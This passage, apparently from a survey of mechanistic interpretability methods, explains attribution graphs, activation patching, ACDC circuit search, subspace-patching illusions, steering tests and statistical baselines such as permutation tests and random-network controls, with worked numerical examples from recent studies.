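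The substitute may also compute the answer differently from the original. When the team ablated latents in the original model, the effects on later latents had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the graph's influence scores. The team also made the same changes in both models. One layer later, the effects in the two models pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers.

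A third assumption is that the same latents stay active when an edge is removed. These latents fire only when their input exceeds a threshold. If the threshold of t in the example is 2, removing the edge of weight 3 reduces t's input from 4 to 1. This switches t off, so its activation falls by 4 instead of 3. A latent that was inactive on the original prompt can also switch on, but the graph has no node for it.

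Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, measured how often this happens in *TopK* SAEs. At each token, these SAEs score every latent and keep only the k with the highest positive scores. Suppose k = 2 and three latents have scores of 5.0, 3.0 and 2.9. If an intervention lowers the second latent's score to 2.8, the third latent replaces it. The activations change from 5.0, 3.0 and 0 to 5.0, 0 and 2.9. A graph that keeps the original selection predicts 5.0, 2.8 and 0, and misses almost all of the change.

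Li tested five public pairs of TopK SAEs on small Pythia models, each pair covering two successive layers. Setting one active latent in the first SAE to zero changed which latents the second selected in 74% to 89% of cases. In those cases, the latents that entered or left the selection accounted for an average of 73% to 84% of the squared change in activations. Reducing the latent's activation by 10% changed the selection in 19% to 25% of cases.

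Li's alternative, the *margin graph*, adds the predicted change to every latent's score and then applies the TopK rule again. For one pair on Pythia-70M, the median relative error after zeroing a latent was 0.121, compared with 0.739 for the standard graph. Predicting no change would give an error of 1. These results apply to TopK SAEs, which keep only a limited number of the highest-scoring latents. On a public pair that kept every latent with a positive score, the standard graph's error was only 0.075. Li did not test the transcoders of Ameisen and colleagues, which use thresholds and do not fix the number of active latents.

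The better predictions of latents did not lead to better predictions of the model's output. Li inserted each graph's predicted activations into Pythia-70M on a subject–verb agreement task and compared the resulting change in the logit difference with the change caused by the real intervention. The average error was 0.285 for the margin graph, 0.146 for the standard graph and 0.237 for predicting no change. When one latent replaces another, the SAE's reconstruction can change more than the model's activation does. The SAE's error term normally absorbs the difference, but Li's test left that term at its old value. A change in which latents are selected may therefore reflect how the SAE describes an activation more than how the model computes its answer. A researcher who only wants the new activations can recompute them directly, which took 2.93 milliseconds for 48 interventions on a graphics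 processor, compared with 10.3 milliseconds for the margin graph.

### Latents that matter only together

Attribution scores are additive, so the predicted effect of changing two latents is the sum of their separate scores. This fails when latents interact. Suppose the task score is the product ab, and both latents go from 1 to 0. Each has a gradient of 1 and an attribution score of −1, so the predicted joint effect is −2, but the true effect is −1. If the researcher starts from the corrupted prompt, where both latents are 0, both gradients are zero and neither latent seems to matter.

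Chen, He and Mesgarani (2026), in *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate (PIE)*, measure such interactions between transcoder latents with a *synergy* score:

Syn(b, c) = M({b, c}) − M({b}) − M({c})

M measures how much task performance the latents in the braces recover. For the product, each latent alone recovers 0 and the two together recover 1, so the synergy is 1. If either latent alone were enough, M would be 1 in all three cases and the synergy would be −1, which indicates redundancy.

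Testing every pair would take too much computation, so the method first ranks the latents by an attribution score and then reconsiders only those near the cutoff. It pairs each of these with eight latents sampled from those well above the cutoff and takes the median synergy. It raises the latent's score if the median is positive, but does not penalise redundant latents, whose median is negative. In Llama-3.2-1B, this kept a latent for tokens starting with "J" that would otherwise have been dropped. That latent had a synergy of 0.156 with a latent for given names and −0.375 with one for "Jacob".

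The gains were modest and appeared mainly in small circuits. On IOI, the team kept the 50 highest-scoring latent activations per prompt and measured the KL divergence between the circuit's output and the full model's. Reranking reduced it from 1.33 to 1.22 in Llama-3.2-1B and from 0.91 to 0.82 in Gemma-2-2B. The original ranking achieved about the same with 75 activations. With 200, reranking made no difference on this task. Even after reranking, the 50-activation circuits had a faithfulness of only 0.30 in Llama and 0.34 in Gemma, so they missed most of the computation.

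### Gradients without corrupted prompts

The patching estimates above usually take their reference values from a corrupted prompt, which is hard to write for tasks that don't fit a template. *Beyond Patching* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents Spectral Circuit Analysis, a method that uses paraphrases instead and computes gradients with respect to the model's weights rather than its activations.

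The team took 100 examples of each task and wrote five paraphrases of each. They averaged the gradients over the paraphrases, which reduces the influence of wording, and grouped them by layer and component type. A singular value decomposition of each group then finds perpendicular directions, in order of how much of the gradients' total squared length they account for. The method keeps enough directions to cover 95%. A head's score is the product of two quantities:

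- the consistency of its group, which is 1 if the gradients of all examples point the same way and 0 if they cancel out;
- the head's share of the retained directions, divided by its number of weights so that large components gain no advantage from their size.

The gradient for a weight matrix combines the activation entering the matrix with the sensitivity of the loss to its output, so it reflects how active the input was. But it includes no replacement value, so the score does not estimate the effect of patching in a particular one. The method also scores attention heads only through the weights that determine what they read and write. Like an attribution graph, it leaves out what determines where they attend.

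Zhang and colleagues tested the method on twelve tasks in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M. On IOI in GPT-2 small, the ten highest-ranked heads were all in Wang and colleagues' 26-head circuit, and EAP-IG did equally well. Ranking heads by gradient size alone did little better than chance on the six tasks the team compared in detail, which suggests that the useful information lies in how the gradients vary across examples.

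The method still relies on some contrasts. Its loss functions compare right answers with wrong ones, and the team used corrupted prompts to evaluate the rankings. Averaging over paraphrases worked better for some tasks than others. On a subject–verb agreement task, gradients differed only 13% as much between paraphrases of one example as between examples. On a task about the colours of objects, the figure was 81%, which means much of the variation came from wording. The team describes the directions the method finds as a way to interpret the model, with no guarantee that the model's computation uses them.

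## What can direct interventions show, and can they judge the other methods?

A direct intervention measures the effect that an attribution score only estimates. The meaning of that measurement depends on the prompt and on what replaced the activation.

### Patching in both directions

A patching experiment uses a clean prompt and a corrupted one, and a researcher can copy an activation from either run into the other. In *denoising*, the researcher runs the model on the corrupted prompt and inserts one activation from the clean run. If the right answer returns, that activation is sufficient to produce it, given everything else the two prompts share. In *noising*, the researcher runs the model on the clean prompt and inserts one activation from the corrupted run. If the right answer disappears, the clean activation it replaced was necessary.

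The two directions can give opposite results for the same component. Suppose activations x and y are both 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. ReLU(z) equals z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. The output 1 − ReLU(1 − x − y) is then an OR gate, which outputs 1 when at least one input is 1, and ReLU(x + y − 1) is an AND gate, which outputs 1 only when both are.

| | Clean output | After noising x | Corrupted output | After denoising x |
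|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR gate | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| AND gate | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Noising one input at a time misses both inputs of the OR gate, while denoising misses both inputs of the AND gate.

Researchers can also patch a whole circuit, or everything outside it. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list the four combinations and the result that a good circuit should give:

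| Prompt | Change | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Corrupt the circuit | Performance collapses |
| Corrupted | Restore the circuit | Performance returns |
| Clean | Corrupt everything else | Performance survives |
| Corrupted | Restore everything else | Performance stays poor |

Researchers can test whether a circuit can do the task by restoring its components in a corrupted run or by corrupting every edge outside it. The second test is stricter because restored components can also send clean information along edges outside the circuit, and corrupting those edges prevents this.

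### Zero, mean and resample ablation

Researchers call an ablation *zero ablation* or *mean ablation* after its reference value. *Resample ablation* is another name for patching.

Suppose a head's output is 6 on the clean prompt, 4 on the corrupted prompt and 5 on average. Zero ablation changes the clean output by −6, mean ablation by −1 and resample ablation by −2. Most of the 6 is constant across the prompts and might carry only the information, used by later layers, that a name comes next. Zero ablation deletes this constant part as well as the part that varies. Mean ablation removes only the varying part, and resample ablation replaces it with the corrupted prompt's.

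Miller and colleagues consider mean and resample ablation more principled than zero ablation, because zero is also an arbitrary value and can give noisy results. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) prefer resampling, citing an argument that even a mean activation can be far from any activation the model produces. But a resampled value comes from one prompt, so its effect depends on which prompt is chosen.

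### Searching for a circuit by intervention

Conmy and colleagues automated the search for a circuit with an algorithm called ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery). It works backwards from the output:

1. Start with the model's full graph and sort the nodes from output to input.
2. At the current node, take one incoming edge and replace the value it carries with its value on the corrupted prompt.
3. Measure how much this increases the KL divergence between the full model's output and the circuit's output.
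4. If the increase is below a threshold τ, remove the edge permanently. Otherwise, put it back.
5. Repeat for the node's other incoming edges, then for the remaining nodes.

Suppose τ is 0.05. Removing one edge raises the divergence from 0 to 0.03, so ACDC drops it. Removing another raises it to 0.07, an increase of 0.04, so ACDC drops that too. Removing a third would raise it to 0.30, so ACDC keeps that one. The circuit's total divergence is now 0.07, which is above τ, because the small increases add up. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) gives a version of the rule that compares the total divergence with τ. That version would have kept the second edge.

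ACDC's search is greedy. It decides on each edge in turn and never restores one it has removed, so the order in which it tests edges can affect the circuit, as Conmy and colleagues found on one of their tasks. ACDC also has to run the model for every edge it tests. On a task where GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, all of which earlier manual work had already identified. On IOI, it tended to miss the heads that make the right name less likely. It found none of them when optimising the logit difference, and with KL divergence it found them only at very small thresholds.

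*Mask optimisation* adjusts all the components together. Conmy and colleagues adapted an existing method, Subnetwork Probing, as follows:

1. Give each component a mask value m between 0 and 1, and replace its activation with m·a + (1 − m)·a′, where a is the clean activation and a′ the corrupted one.
2. Use gradient descent on the masks, with the model's weights fixed, to reduce the KL divergence from the full model plus λ times a penalty for keeping components.
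3. Round every mask to 0 or 1, and keep the components whose mask is 1.
4. Repeat with other values of λ to obtain larger or smaller circuits.

This avoids deciding on one edge at a time, as ACDC does, but it gives the optimiser more freedom to fit the output. On one task, the optimiser could partly reproduce the original model's predictions even in a network whose weights the researchers had scrambled.

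### Which disputes can an intervention settle?

The case for interventions is strongest when the scores being judged are meant to predict intervention results with less compute. Patching with the same reference value and output measure shows how accurately an attribution score estimates the effect. Interventions can also expose a misleading correlation, because setting an activation directly will not change the behaviour if some other concept drives both.

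Some evidence also suggests that searching by intervention finds circuits that work better. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports that, in models with more than 160 million parameters, ACDC circuits recovered 79% to 99% of the full model's accuracy, while circuits of the same size from the gradient method EAP-IG recovered 2% to 15%. The comparison is probably biased towards ACDC, because ACDC chooses edges by their effect under ablation. Syed and colleagues instead compared circuits with those already published for three tasks, and found that plain EAP, without integrated gradients, did better than ACDC (recounted in Atkinson and Prakash's 2024 course notes, *Automatic Circuit Discovery*).

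An intervention cannot show which of two scores is right if they measure different quantities. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) compares two such quantities in reward models, which give a response a single score for quality and help to train chat models. The reward is r = w · h + b, where h is the final residual stream, w is a fixed vector and b is a constant. Since h is a sum of component outputs, a component with output c has a *direct contribution* of w · c. The second quantity is the change in reward when a component is patched with its activations from the other response in a pair of one preferred and one rejected response.

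These were the leading components for helpfulness in Skywork-Reward, a model with 32 layers numbered from 0:

| Direct contribution | Patching effect |
|---|---|
| MLP 31: 5.60 | MLP 0: 30.31 |
| MLP 30: 1.90 | MLP 1: 11.53 |
| MLP 29: 0.91 | Attention 0: 6.09 |

The two rankings had a correlation of −0.445 across all 64 attention and MLP blocks. The correlation averaged over three types of preference was −0.256 for Skywork-Reward and −0.027 for ArmoRM, another reward model.

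Both rankings can be correct because a direct contribution includes only the path from a component straight to the output, while patching also includes every path through later layers. Suppose an early component adds 0.1 to the reward directly, and a late component uses that component's output to add 5. The late component has the larger direct contribution. But removing the early component lowers the reward by 5.1, because the late component can then no longer add its 5, while removing the late component lowers it by 5.

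This does not explain why the late MLPs in the table had patching effects near zero. Nadaf suggests that parallel paths compensate for them but did not test this, and MLP 31 has no later block that could compensate for it. Perhaps MLP 31 adds nearly the same amount to both responses, in which case swapping its output would change little.

The early layers' large effects may also partly reflect the disruption of mixing two different texts, since one patch changed the reward by 30 units, while preferred and rejected helpfulness responses differed by only 6.4 on average. Nadaf patched only one pair of responses for each type of preference, and for correctness the largest effects came from attention in the middle layers. The finding that early layers have the largest effects is therefore much less secure than the finding that late MLPs make the largest direct contributions, which is based on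 about 200 pairs for each type.

### The result depends on the ablation

Miller et al. retested the IOI circuit that Wang et al. had found in GPT-2 small. The original test used mean ablation of whole components at specific token positions, and the circuit kept 87% of the full model's logit difference. The circuit scored lower with resample ablation than with mean ablation, and lower when they ablated at every token position instead of specific ones. It scored much higher when they ablated edges instead of whole components. When they ablated edges at specific positions, which matches the original hypothesis most closely, the median score was well above 100%.

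The result also depended on whether the percentage was calculated before or after averaging over prompts. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 2 and 2. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's average gives 80%. Calculating the percentage for each prompt first gives 50% and 200%, which average 125%. Miller and colleagues found a similar increase on the real data, and also found that the circuit matched the model on average but was far off on many individual prompts.

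These choices can change which circuit is correct, as well as its score. Miller and colleagues showed this with a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, which calculates the proportion of earlier characters that are "x". One edge carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. Resample ablation replaces this information with an identical copy, so the circuit needs the edge only under zero ablation, which destroys the information. Conmy and colleagues had tested search methods using resample ablation, but compared the results with a reference circuit that was correct for zero ablation. When Miller and colleagues made the ablation and the reference circuit match, ACDC, mask optimisation and a gradient method all recovered the circuit perfectly.

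Researchers can use interventions to judge a circuit only after deciding what counts as part of the task. For indirect object identification (IOI), Miller and colleagues suggest zero ablation if the circuit should include the mechanism that recognises that a name should come next, and mean ablation if it should explain only which name the model picks.

### Other components can compensate

Removing a component shows how well the model performs without it, which can differ from what the component was doing before. For example, Conmy and colleagues built an OR gate into a toy transformer. Both inputs are active on the clean prompt, but removing either one alone leaves the output at 1. ACDC removed one input and then kept the other, because removing both would have changed the output. Mask optimisation also found only one input.

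In real models, previously inactive components can compensate when a researcher ablates another component. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, cite earlier work on these backup components. A small ablation effect therefore does not refute a high attribution or activation score. Denoising reveals both inputs of the OR gate, and ablating them together shows that the output depends on the pair. In a large model, however, the researcher may not know which components to ablate together.

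### Patching a subspace can open an unused pathway

Researchers often patch along a single direction v instead of replacing a whole activation. To copy the value from prompt A to prompt B, they compute

h_B + (v · h_A − v · h_B) v

where v has length one. Makelov and colleagues show that this can change the output through a direction the model was not using.

Suppose an activation has two coordinates. Its *disconnected* coordinate is 1 on prompt A and −1 on prompt B, but no later component reads it. Its *dormant* coordinate would change the output, but it is 0 on both prompts. The activations are thus (1, 0) and (−1, 0). Let v be (1, 1)/√2, which mixes the two coordinates. Patching from A to B along v gives

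(−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)

The patch moves the dormant coordinate from 0 to 1, which changes the output. Neither prompt activates this coordinate, but the patch does, using a difference that doesn't affect the model's output. Replacing the whole activation would have given (1, 0) and left the output unchanged.

MLP blocks have many disconnected directions because their hidden activations have more dimensions than their outputs. Makelov and colleagues found an example on the IOI task using distributed alignment search, which trains a direction so that patching along it changes the answer. The direction seemed to encode a name's position, but it lay in an MLP layer that contributed very little to the known circuit.

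Such a result could also arise if the layer contains two directions that both carry the name's position and normally cancel each other's effects, in which case the patch would separate two real signals. Makelov and colleagues accept that this is mathematically possible but think it is implausible as a general explanation, since almost every MLP layer between two communicating components would need such a pair. They do not reject subspace patching altogether. They found a direction for the name's position that passed further tests of its role in the circuit, and they argue that the residual stream is less prone to the illusion. Comparing a subspace patch with a patch of the whole component is a useful check, but compensation can also make the whole-component effect small.

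### Steering a feature that the model may not use

Steering can push an activation far beyond the values ordinary text produces, so a change in behaviour does not show that the model normally relies on that feature. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, tested two published latents in Gemma 2 2B-IT, a small chat model. One fires more on names the model can recall facts about, and the other fires more on unfamiliar names. Earlier work had connected the unknown-name latent with *abstention*, where the model declines to answer.

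Steering with the unknown-name latent raised abstention from 33.0% to 79.0% on 400 questions about unfamiliar names. Che and Li then set the latent to a chosen value at the last token of the name on another 400 questions. Setting it to 15.5, near the top of its normal range, raised abstention by 1.5 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −1.2 to 4.2. Setting it to 117.8, the level steering had reached, raised abstention by 12.0 points, but the highest unedited value on these questions was 31.7. The original steering also changed every later token of the prompt, which may explain part of its larger effect.

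They next measured how much of the natural difference between two prompts a feature carries. Let c₁ be a prompt about an unfamiliar name, c₀ a matched prompt about a familiar one, and Z₁ and Z₀ the feature's natural values on them. Y(c, Z) is the average abstention when prompt c runs with value Z. The natural difference is Δ = Y(c₁, Z₁) − Y(c₀, Z₀), and the two main scores are

installation = [Y(c₀, Z₁) − Y(c₀, Z₀)] / Δ

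removal = [Y(c₁, Z₁) − Y(c₁, Z₀)] / Δ

Installing a feature measures how sufficient it is for the behaviour, and removing it measures how much the model depends on it. A third score, *rescue*, measures how much of the lost behaviour returns when researchers disrupt an earlier part of the model and then restore the feature. Che and Li treat the higher of the removal and rescue scores as the evidence that the model uses the feature.

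For example, Llama 3.1 8B abstained on 120 of 400 prompts with familiar names and 299 of 400 with unfamiliar names, a difference of 179. Che and Li tested the direction between the mean activations for the two kinds of name. Installing the direction's unfamiliar-name values on familiar-name prompts raised abstentions from 120 to 280, so installation was 160/179, or 0.89. Removing those values on unfamiliar-name prompts lowered abstentions only from 299 to 287, so removal was 12/179, or 0.07.

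| Feature tested | Installation | Removal | Rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 147 subject–verb agreement latents, Pythia-70M | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| Known–unknown direction, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.26 |
| Known–unknown direction, Gemma 2 2B-IT | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.09 |
| Unknown-name latent, Gemma 2 2B-IT | 0.12 | 0.07 | Not run |
| Known-name latent, Gemma 2 2B-IT | 0.05 | 0.20 | Not run |

The agreement latents that Marks and colleagues identified passed all three tests on new nouns. In a similar test, random sets of latents had far smaller effects. The published name latents accounted for little of the difference, but those estimates use only 148 pairs. The interval for installing the unknown-name latent runs from −0.10 to 0.34, so it could still play a modest role.

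The evidence against the known-name latent is stronger on another task. Asking about something by its common name instead of a rare one improved the model's accuracy by 11.2 percentage points over 500 pairs. Copying the whole residual stream at the name's last token from the common-name prompt to the rare-name prompt recovered 10.6 of those points. Copying only the latent's value changed accuracy by −0.2 points, with an interval from −2.0 to 1.6.

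The low removal score for Llama is harder to interpret because, as Che and Li point out, later components may have compensated and the model may spread the computation over several tokens and layers. For example, they found that setting a direction for refusing instructions in Gemma to zero at one layer and token lowered refusal by 5 percentage points, while ablating it at every layer and token lowered refusal by 45.

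The way a researcher writes a value into the model also affects the scores. For the agreement latents, Che and Li first added the requested changes along the SAE's directions. They then tried an edit that matched the requested latent values much more closely when the SAE encoded the result. With the second edit, installation fell from 0.95 to 0.80 and rescue from 0.88 to 0.56, while removal stayed about the same. The more exact edit reproduced the behaviour less well because the model's later layers take the residual stream as input, not the SAE's latents, and the two edits change that stream differently.

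## What does a statistical baseline rule out?

In Che and Li's tests, random sets of latents had far smaller effects than the agreement latents. Without that comparison, a large effect might only show that the model reacts to any change of that size. Researchers call several such comparisons "baselines", and each rules out a different explanation.

| Statistical baseline | What it gives | Explanation it can rule out |
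|---|---|---|
| Null distribution | The scores of the same analysis on shuffled labels | The score arose by chance |
| Random control | The result for an arbitrary feature, a circuit of the same size, or a network with random weights | Anything comparable would have given this result |
| Simpler method | The result of an easier analysis, such as a probe on raw activations | An easier tool would have done as well |

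A result can beat one baseline but not another. For example, Moghadasi and Ghaderi's SAE latents predicted GPT-2 small's failures far better than guessing, but hardly better than the raw activations did.

### A permutation test, step by step

A permutation test builds the null distribution from the researcher's own data. In the earlier example, a latent had activations of 2, 4, 6 and 8 on four failures and 0, 2, 0 and 2 on four successes.

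1. Compute the score with the true labels. Here the difference of class means is 4.
2. Shuffle the labels among the prompts, keeping four of each. This breaks any link between the latent and the behaviour but leaves the activations alone.
3. Compute the score again.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times. The resulting scores form the null distribution.
5. Find the share of scores at least as high as the true one. This is the p-value.

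There are 70 ways to assign these labels, so a researcher can try them all. Three of them, including the true one, give a difference of 4, so p = 3/70, or about 0.043. Counting differences of −4 as well doubles p to 0.086.

Larger datasets have too many arrangements to try, so researchers draw B shuffles at random. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper on false discoveries, uses the standard formula:

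p = (1 + number of shuffled scores at least as high as the true score) / (B + 1)

The added 1s count the true labelling as one of the possible arrangements, so p can never be zero. With 100 shuffles, the smallest possible value is 1/101, or about 0.0099. *IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) leaves out the 1s in a similar test of features linked to reward hacking. A feature therefore gets a p-value of zero if no random sample matches it, and a p-value of zero passes any correction for multiple tests.

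A good shuffle breaks only the relationship being tested. In *Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations*, Setlur, Mihajlovic and Lee (2026) studied ESM-2, a model that reads proteins as sequences of amino acids. They trained classifiers to predict where each of 10,240 latents fires, given the protein's local shape. Then they shuffled the active positions within each protein, keeping the number of active positions the same. They repeated the shuffle 100 times per latent and applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction.

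Setlur and colleagues found that shape significantly predicted between 84% and 94% of the latents in the three layers they report. But as they point out, significance measures departure from the null distribution, not predictive strength. Their latents fire at about 1% of positions, so a random classifier scores only about 0.01 on their scale from 0 to 1, and a weak classifier can reliably score higher.

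The test should also rerun every step that used the labels after each shuffle. Setlur and colleagues trained each classifier on the true labels and reused it for the shuffled ones, which could inflate the true score relative to the shuffled scores. In one layer, they retrained the classifiers after every shuffle, and the number of significant latents fell by only about 0.3%.

### The highest score among thousands

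A researcher who picks a latent in advance only needs to compare its score with that latent's own null distribution. But if the researcher searches thousands of latents and reports the top one, the comparison needs the null distribution of the highest score among all the latents searched.

Suppose 32,000 latents have nothing to do with a behaviour, and each gets an independent score from a standard normal distribution. Any given latent has about a 3 in 100,000 chance of scoring above 4, but the chance that at least one does is about 64%. A highest score of about 4 is therefore unsurprising among 32,000 latents, even though it would be remarkable for a single latent chosen in advance.

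The remedy is to score all the latents after each shuffle and record only the largest score. The test then compares the true maximum with the maxima from the shuffles. Each shuffle moves whole samples, so latents that fire together still do, and the test accounts for their dependence.

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, ran this test on Qwen3-1.7B, a small chat model. They collected 2,000 answers to introspective questions, such as what fascinates the model, and 2,000 answers to practical requests, such as asking for a recipe. They then compared the mean activations of about 32,000 latents on 1,633 introspective answers that used words like "consciousness" with those on 1,994 practical answers.

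The largest difference was 31.55. Over 200 random regroupings of the answers, the largest difference averaged 1.43, with 95% of the values between 0.60 and 3.34. None reached 31.55, so p = 1/201, just under 0.005. This is the smallest p-value that 200 regroupings can give, so the size of the gap is a better guide to the strength of the result.

The test is strong evidence that at least one latent responds differently to the two kinds of text. Such a difference is easy to find, since text about consciousness and recipes for tomato soup share little vocabulary. The shuffles also treated the 100 answers to each question as independent, although answers to the same question tend to resemble each other. Keeping all the answers to a question together when shuffling would have been a stricter test.

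The test's result also depends on the choice of score. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen used the raw difference because dividing it by the spread across latents gave misleading results. Shuffling the labels shrinks all the differences and therefore their spread, so after the division the top latent can score higher with random labels than with true ones.

### What steering showed about a labelled latent

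The difference of 31.55 belongs to latent 32,345, which ranked 15th on the combined score that Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen used to choose latents. One of the latents they steered, 26,221, was also in their top 50. They had labelled it "AI self-disclaimer" because it fired most strongly on answers in which the model denied having thoughts or emotions.

They asked the model eight questions about its identity, such as "Are you sentient?", and collected 96 answers at each steering strength.

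| Steering strength | −1000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a disclaimer | 3.1% | 72.9% | 87.5% | 34.4% | 0% |

At +500, the model began to describe itself as deep in contemplation instead of mostly giving disclaimers. If this direction simply produced disclaimers, adding more of it should have kept them common. However, many of the answers at +500 were damaged. Only 12 of the 96 had a varied vocabulary and no repeated five-word phrase, compared with 89 of 96 without steering.

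A latent in Gemma-2-2B-it gave a clearer result. Its label also mentioned disclaimers, and steering it at −200 reduced the share of answers containing them from 97.2% to 61.1%. The share in which the model spoke as "we" rose from 5.6% to 100%, and 88.9% of the answers passed the same check for repetition and vocabulary. Both labels described the text on which a latent fired, but neither predicted what the direction would do at other strengths. A permutation test could not have shown this, because it uses only activations on text the model had already written.

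### Matching a random control

Random controls can help researchers interpret a steering result. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen subtracted three latents from Qwen at once: the disclaimer latent, one for philosophy of mind and one for wonder. The model then filled 7 of 72 answers with meaningless codes, such as "Vc. 100+" in place of an ingredient's quantity.

To check whether a large push in any direction would have the same effect, the researchers tried 50 random directions, at a strength that changed the length and angle of the residual stream about as much as the three latents had. Codes appeared in 6 of 2,400 answers (0.25%), compared with 9.7% for the latents.

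Random directions differ from latents, which an SAE learns from real activations. A stricter control used five other sets of three latents that were active on the practical answers. The researchers matched these sets to the original on the size of the combined push and limited the overlap between their directions. None of the 360 answers contained the codes.

These controls make it unlikely that the codes came from the size of the push or from removing any three active latents, but they do not show that the original three did more damage overall. By a basic check for loops and very short answers, the original set ruined 4.2% of answers, while the other sets ruined between 8.3% and 54.2%. Using that measure, the researchers would have reached the opposite conclusion about which set was special.

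### The dead salmon argument

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs. The analysis had tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that interpretability has similar false positives, and that such a correction removes only the easy ones. Probes, SAEs and circuit searches can return plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. Their results on a trained network may be far above chance and still be no better than their results on an untrained one.

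The paper's direct remedy is to randomise the network's weights instead of shuffling labels. The researcher does this many times, applies the whole method to each random network, and compares the scores using the formula above. This shows the scores that the architecture and input text produce before any training, rather than the scores expected by chance, which shuffled labels give.

The paper tries this with linear probes and 100 randomised networks per task. Probes on every layer of BERT predicted whether a film review was positive much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the randomised networks. When the task was to identify parts of speech, only probes on BERT's middle layers did significantly better than those on the randomised networks.

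A layer that fails this test may still contain the information. Individual words carry a lot of information about sentiment and parts of speech, and much of that information survives a pass through random layers, so the comparison measures what training added.

The third task shows this more directly, because the random networks kept the trained embeddings of Pythia-160M. A probe on the embeddings of place names alone explained about 45% of the variance in latitude and longitude. After the random layers, a probe explained only about 38%. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and the difference was clearly significant by the end of the network.

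Other nulls include reinitialising a single block, rotating the activations at random and using a partly trained checkpoint. Several of these take little compute, and 20 random draws are enough for a p-value below 0.05.

The paper also proposes, more broadly, that researchers treat every explanation as a statistical estimate. They would state what question it answers, what kinds of explanation they considered and how they measured its error. They would also report the uncertainty and any other explanations that fit equally well. Comparison with random networks can't show which of these explanations is right, since two incompatible ones may both outperform every random network. The paper considers this *non-identifiability* the deeper problem.

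One objection is that better methods will fix these failures without a new statistical framework. The paper argues that many of the proposed fixes, such as limiting what a probe can memorise, are already statistical, and that researchers introduce them one method at a time. The paper exempts exploratory work, which is meant to generate hypotheses.

### SAEs trained on random transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, made this comparison for SAEs. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and trained SAEs on the residual streams of five variants:

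- the ordinary trained model;
- a model with all its weights redrawn at random, keeping the mean and variance of each weight matrix;
- the same, but with the trained token embeddings and output weights left in place;
- the model as it was before training;
- a control in which the trained model received fresh random noise for each token, so that a word had no consistent representation.

They sampled 100 latents from each SAE. A language model wrote a description of each latent from text that activated it, then used the description to judge whether highlighted tokens in other examples activated the latent. The score was the AUC of these judgements, where 0.5 is chance.

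In Pythia-6.9B, the results for the trained and random models overlapped, while the noise control stayed near chance. The gap between trained and random models was wider at smaller model sizes. Heap and colleagues cite earlier work that agrees with this, in which description scores separated trained one-layer transformers from random ones. They also cite a study of chess in which SAEs found much more meaningful structure in trained models than in random ones. They suggest that language is different because its concepts are already rare and distinct in the input.

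The latents differed in a way the scores did not capture. In the trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, while latents in the random models tended to respond to only one or a few tokens in every layer. A description such as "the word *keys*" can be perfectly accurate for such a latent, so a high score does not require any learned computation.

Heap and colleagues' result counts against using an average description score as evidence that a latent reflects something the model learned, but they do not conclude that SAEs find nothing in trained models. A random network still passes on the structure of its input, and an SAE may describe that structure faithfully.

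### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the language model intact and randomised part of the SAE. An SAE has an *encoder*, which determines when each latent fires, and a *decoder*, which holds the latents' directions. The team tested three restricted versions:

- **Frozen decoder:** the directions are random and never change, but the encoder learns.
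- **Frozen encoder:** the encoder's weights are random and never change, but the directions and the thresholds for firing are learned.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** the directions start at random and can move, but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with where they started.

They trained these on activations from Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, using 500 million tokens for each SAE. Their headline comparison is:

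| Measure | Restricted SAEs | Fully trained SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained by the reconstruction | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy of automatic descriptions | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Probing with a few latents | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Targeted edits to the model's knowledge | 0.73 | 0.72 |

An SAE can therefore do well on these measures without being free to learn both its directions and when they fire. But every restricted version still learns something, and the soft-frozen decoder has a lot of freedom. A unit-length direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point has a component of √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6 that it can learn. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of only about 0.02, so a component of 0.6 could carry a lot of meaning. Korznikov and colleagues suspect instead that ordinary SAEs also improve mainly through small adjustments that largely preserve what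 their latents mean. We can't tell from the scores alone which reading is right.

The team also built artificial data with known features. Each activation had 100 dimensions and was a sum of about 20 features drawn from 3,200 random directions. They trained SAEs with 3,200 latents and checked how many of the true directions had a close match.

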